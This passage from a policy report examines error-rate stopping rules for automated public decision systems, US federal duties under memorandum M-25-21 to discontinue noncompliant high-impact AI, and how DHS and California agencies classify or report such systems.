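| 10% | 91% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

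The rule reacts quickly to a system that is far over the limit and slowly to one that is slightly over it. Errors can also build up between monthly audits. If the error rate jumps from 4% to 10% just after an audit, an agency making 10,000 decisions a month will make about 600 extra errors before the next one. Auditing 50 decisions a week would give earlier warning, but the agency would have to calculate new limits for the smaller samples.

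#### Repeated testing

The agency takes the 1.5% risk of a false stop every month, so a system whose error rate stays at exactly 4% has a 17% chance of an unnecessary suspension over a year and about a 60% chance over five years. Raising the limit from 15 errors to 17 cuts the yearly chance to under 4%. But the check would then miss a system with a 10% error rate in about one month in five, though rarely two months in a row.

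Repeated testing can also work in the owner's favour. A system with an 8% error rate has a 36% chance of passing any one audit, but that rises to 74% if the owner can repeat a failed audit and keep the best of three results. The agency should therefore count every audit and set a stricter test for restarting a system than for continuing it. For example, it could allow a restart only if a fresh sample of 200 contains no more than eight errors. A system still at 8% would pass less than 2% of the time, while one repaired to a 2% error rate would pass 98% of the time.

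#### Who sets the tolerance

At 10,000 decisions a month, a 4% error rate means 400 wrong decisions, and statistics can't determine whether that is acceptable. An owner who has promised savings will want a high limit, while a claimant will want no errors at all. Someone who doesn't gain from the savings, such as the independent authority or a legislature, should therefore set the limit after hearing from the people the errors would harm. The measured error rate of the manual process is a good starting point, because a limit far below it would often send people back to a process that makes more errors.

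Whoever sets the limit should publish it before launch and should not be able to raise it while the system is suspended. They also have to say what the 4% is a percentage of. In the made-up benefits agency from the first section, the overall error rate was 10.5% but about 70% of the fraud flags were false, so false fraud flags need their own limit. Where one error can kill, a single unexplained death should be enough to suspend the system while someone investigates.

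### What US federal agencies must do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the main US rules on when a federal agency must stop using AI. Known as M-25-21, it was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president. The memorandum's strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services.

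Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, and offer appeals where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this for existing systems. They had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

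This is a real duty to stop, and stronger than anything that applied to Phoenix or MiDAS. But it depends more on whether the agency has followed the required practices than on how often the system is wrong. Vought also tells agencies to plan for discontinuing AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but doesn't give a number or say when they must choose one. An agency could fill that gap with a stopping rule like the one above. If it doesn't, it can decide what counts as appropriate after seeing the results.

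The independent reviewer can comment on the system but can't block it. Another official accepts the risk, and Vought encourages agencies to give that role to someone accountable for the project's outcome. That person understands the work but is likely to want the system to continue. Each agency's chief AI officer has a similar conflict of interest, because they both promote AI adoption and grant waivers from the safeguards.

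To grant a waiver, the chief AI officer must find in writing that a safeguard would increase risks overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground sensibly covers cases where stopping does more harm. The second could reward an agency for getting rid of its fallback, because one with nobody left to do the work by hand can truthfully say that stopping would be unacceptable. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, with some exceptions, publish a summary.

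The memorandum does not cover national security systems or software that follows only human-written rules. A formula like Robodebt's or an accounting program like Horizon would therefore fall outside it.

#### The deadline of April 2026

Most agencies were far from ready before the deadline. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories and found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information on safeguards.

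FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies what they had done to meet the AI risk management deadline, and some did not reply (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not published updates.

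So the deadline did get some agencies to act. But the inventories only show whether an agency filled in a form, not how good its testing was or how many errors it found.

### Classifying a system out of the rules

An agency can avoid the duty to stop by deciding that a system is not high-impact. Around the time of the deadline, the Department of Energy did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. Those decisions may well be right, since a general office assistant is seldom the basis for decisions about people's rights. But across the government, agencies had put 110 uses in a category for systems presumed to be high-impact but "determined not", according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

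Many agencies gave the reason that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, and that asking whether the AI is part of the decision process would be much easier. Friedler's test is clearer, but it would also cover many harmless search tools.

#### Homeland Security and the human reviewer

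The Department of Homeland Security has relied on this wording more than most. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports that, of the 238 uses in one of the department's inventories, it classed 55 as high-impact and 49 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The 49 include ELITE, a Palantir app that immigration agents use to map potential deportation targets. Just Security reports that the department made its argument before the current rules existed, when it classed some tools as not affecting rights because a person reviewed their output.

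Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026) that people can't review an output without being influenced by it. One example is a set of surveillance towers that alert border agents when they detect what is probably a person. DHS says the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it was trained to detect. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

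Both descriptions are accurate. An agent who arrives can see whether anyone is there, so an arrest depends less on the alert than the decision to send her does. But she can't correct for the people the tower didn't flag, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that reviewers often fail to correct errors they could see. Vought also wrote that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a reviewer doesn't by itself exempt a use. An agency that relies on a reviewer should have to show that the reviewer catches the system's mistakes, for instance by planting errors in the system's output. It should also show that it can keep paying for the review, which an Agriculture Department official told Will was no longer tenable there.

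The department updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, it had filled in most of the missing safeguards and raised one airport screening tool to high-impact. It had also retired two high-impact tools at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), one of which had scored people since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. Other changes went the opposite way:

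- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed.
- ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the safeguards if they are limited in scale and length.

A new Homeland Security directive that took effect in September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should continue to apply to whatever the department classes as high-impact, which makes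 that classification more important.

Central government guidance can also loosen a stopping rule. Vought listed pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact. In August 2026, the government's personnel office told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

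#### California's missing systems

California's definition is broader. A 2023 law requires state agencies to report every "high-risk" automated system that assists or replaces human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, so agencies must report a system even if a person reviews its output. Yet agencies at first reported none, and a year later they reported six, according to Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*. One of the six, COMPAS, a tool that assesses prisoners, had been in use for at least ten years. The state's employment department had also used a fraud detector that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020.

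California found more systems the second time partly because it asked more questions. But each agency still classifies its own systems, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). The department surveyed 182 agencies and then interviewed those that had reported a high-risk system. Six of them withdrew their entries. Some were probably right to, since one system analysed bills in the legislature. However, interviewing agencies that reported a system is a poor way to find systems that other agencies left out.

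Listing a system can still reveal useful facts. The inventory describes a score that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. The highest score bars people from certain community programmes, and the prison department can't change a computer-generated score. Anyone who disputes their score has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. Outsiders can question that arrangement now that the state has described it. To find systems still missing from the inventory, an auditor would have to sample the agencies that reported none.
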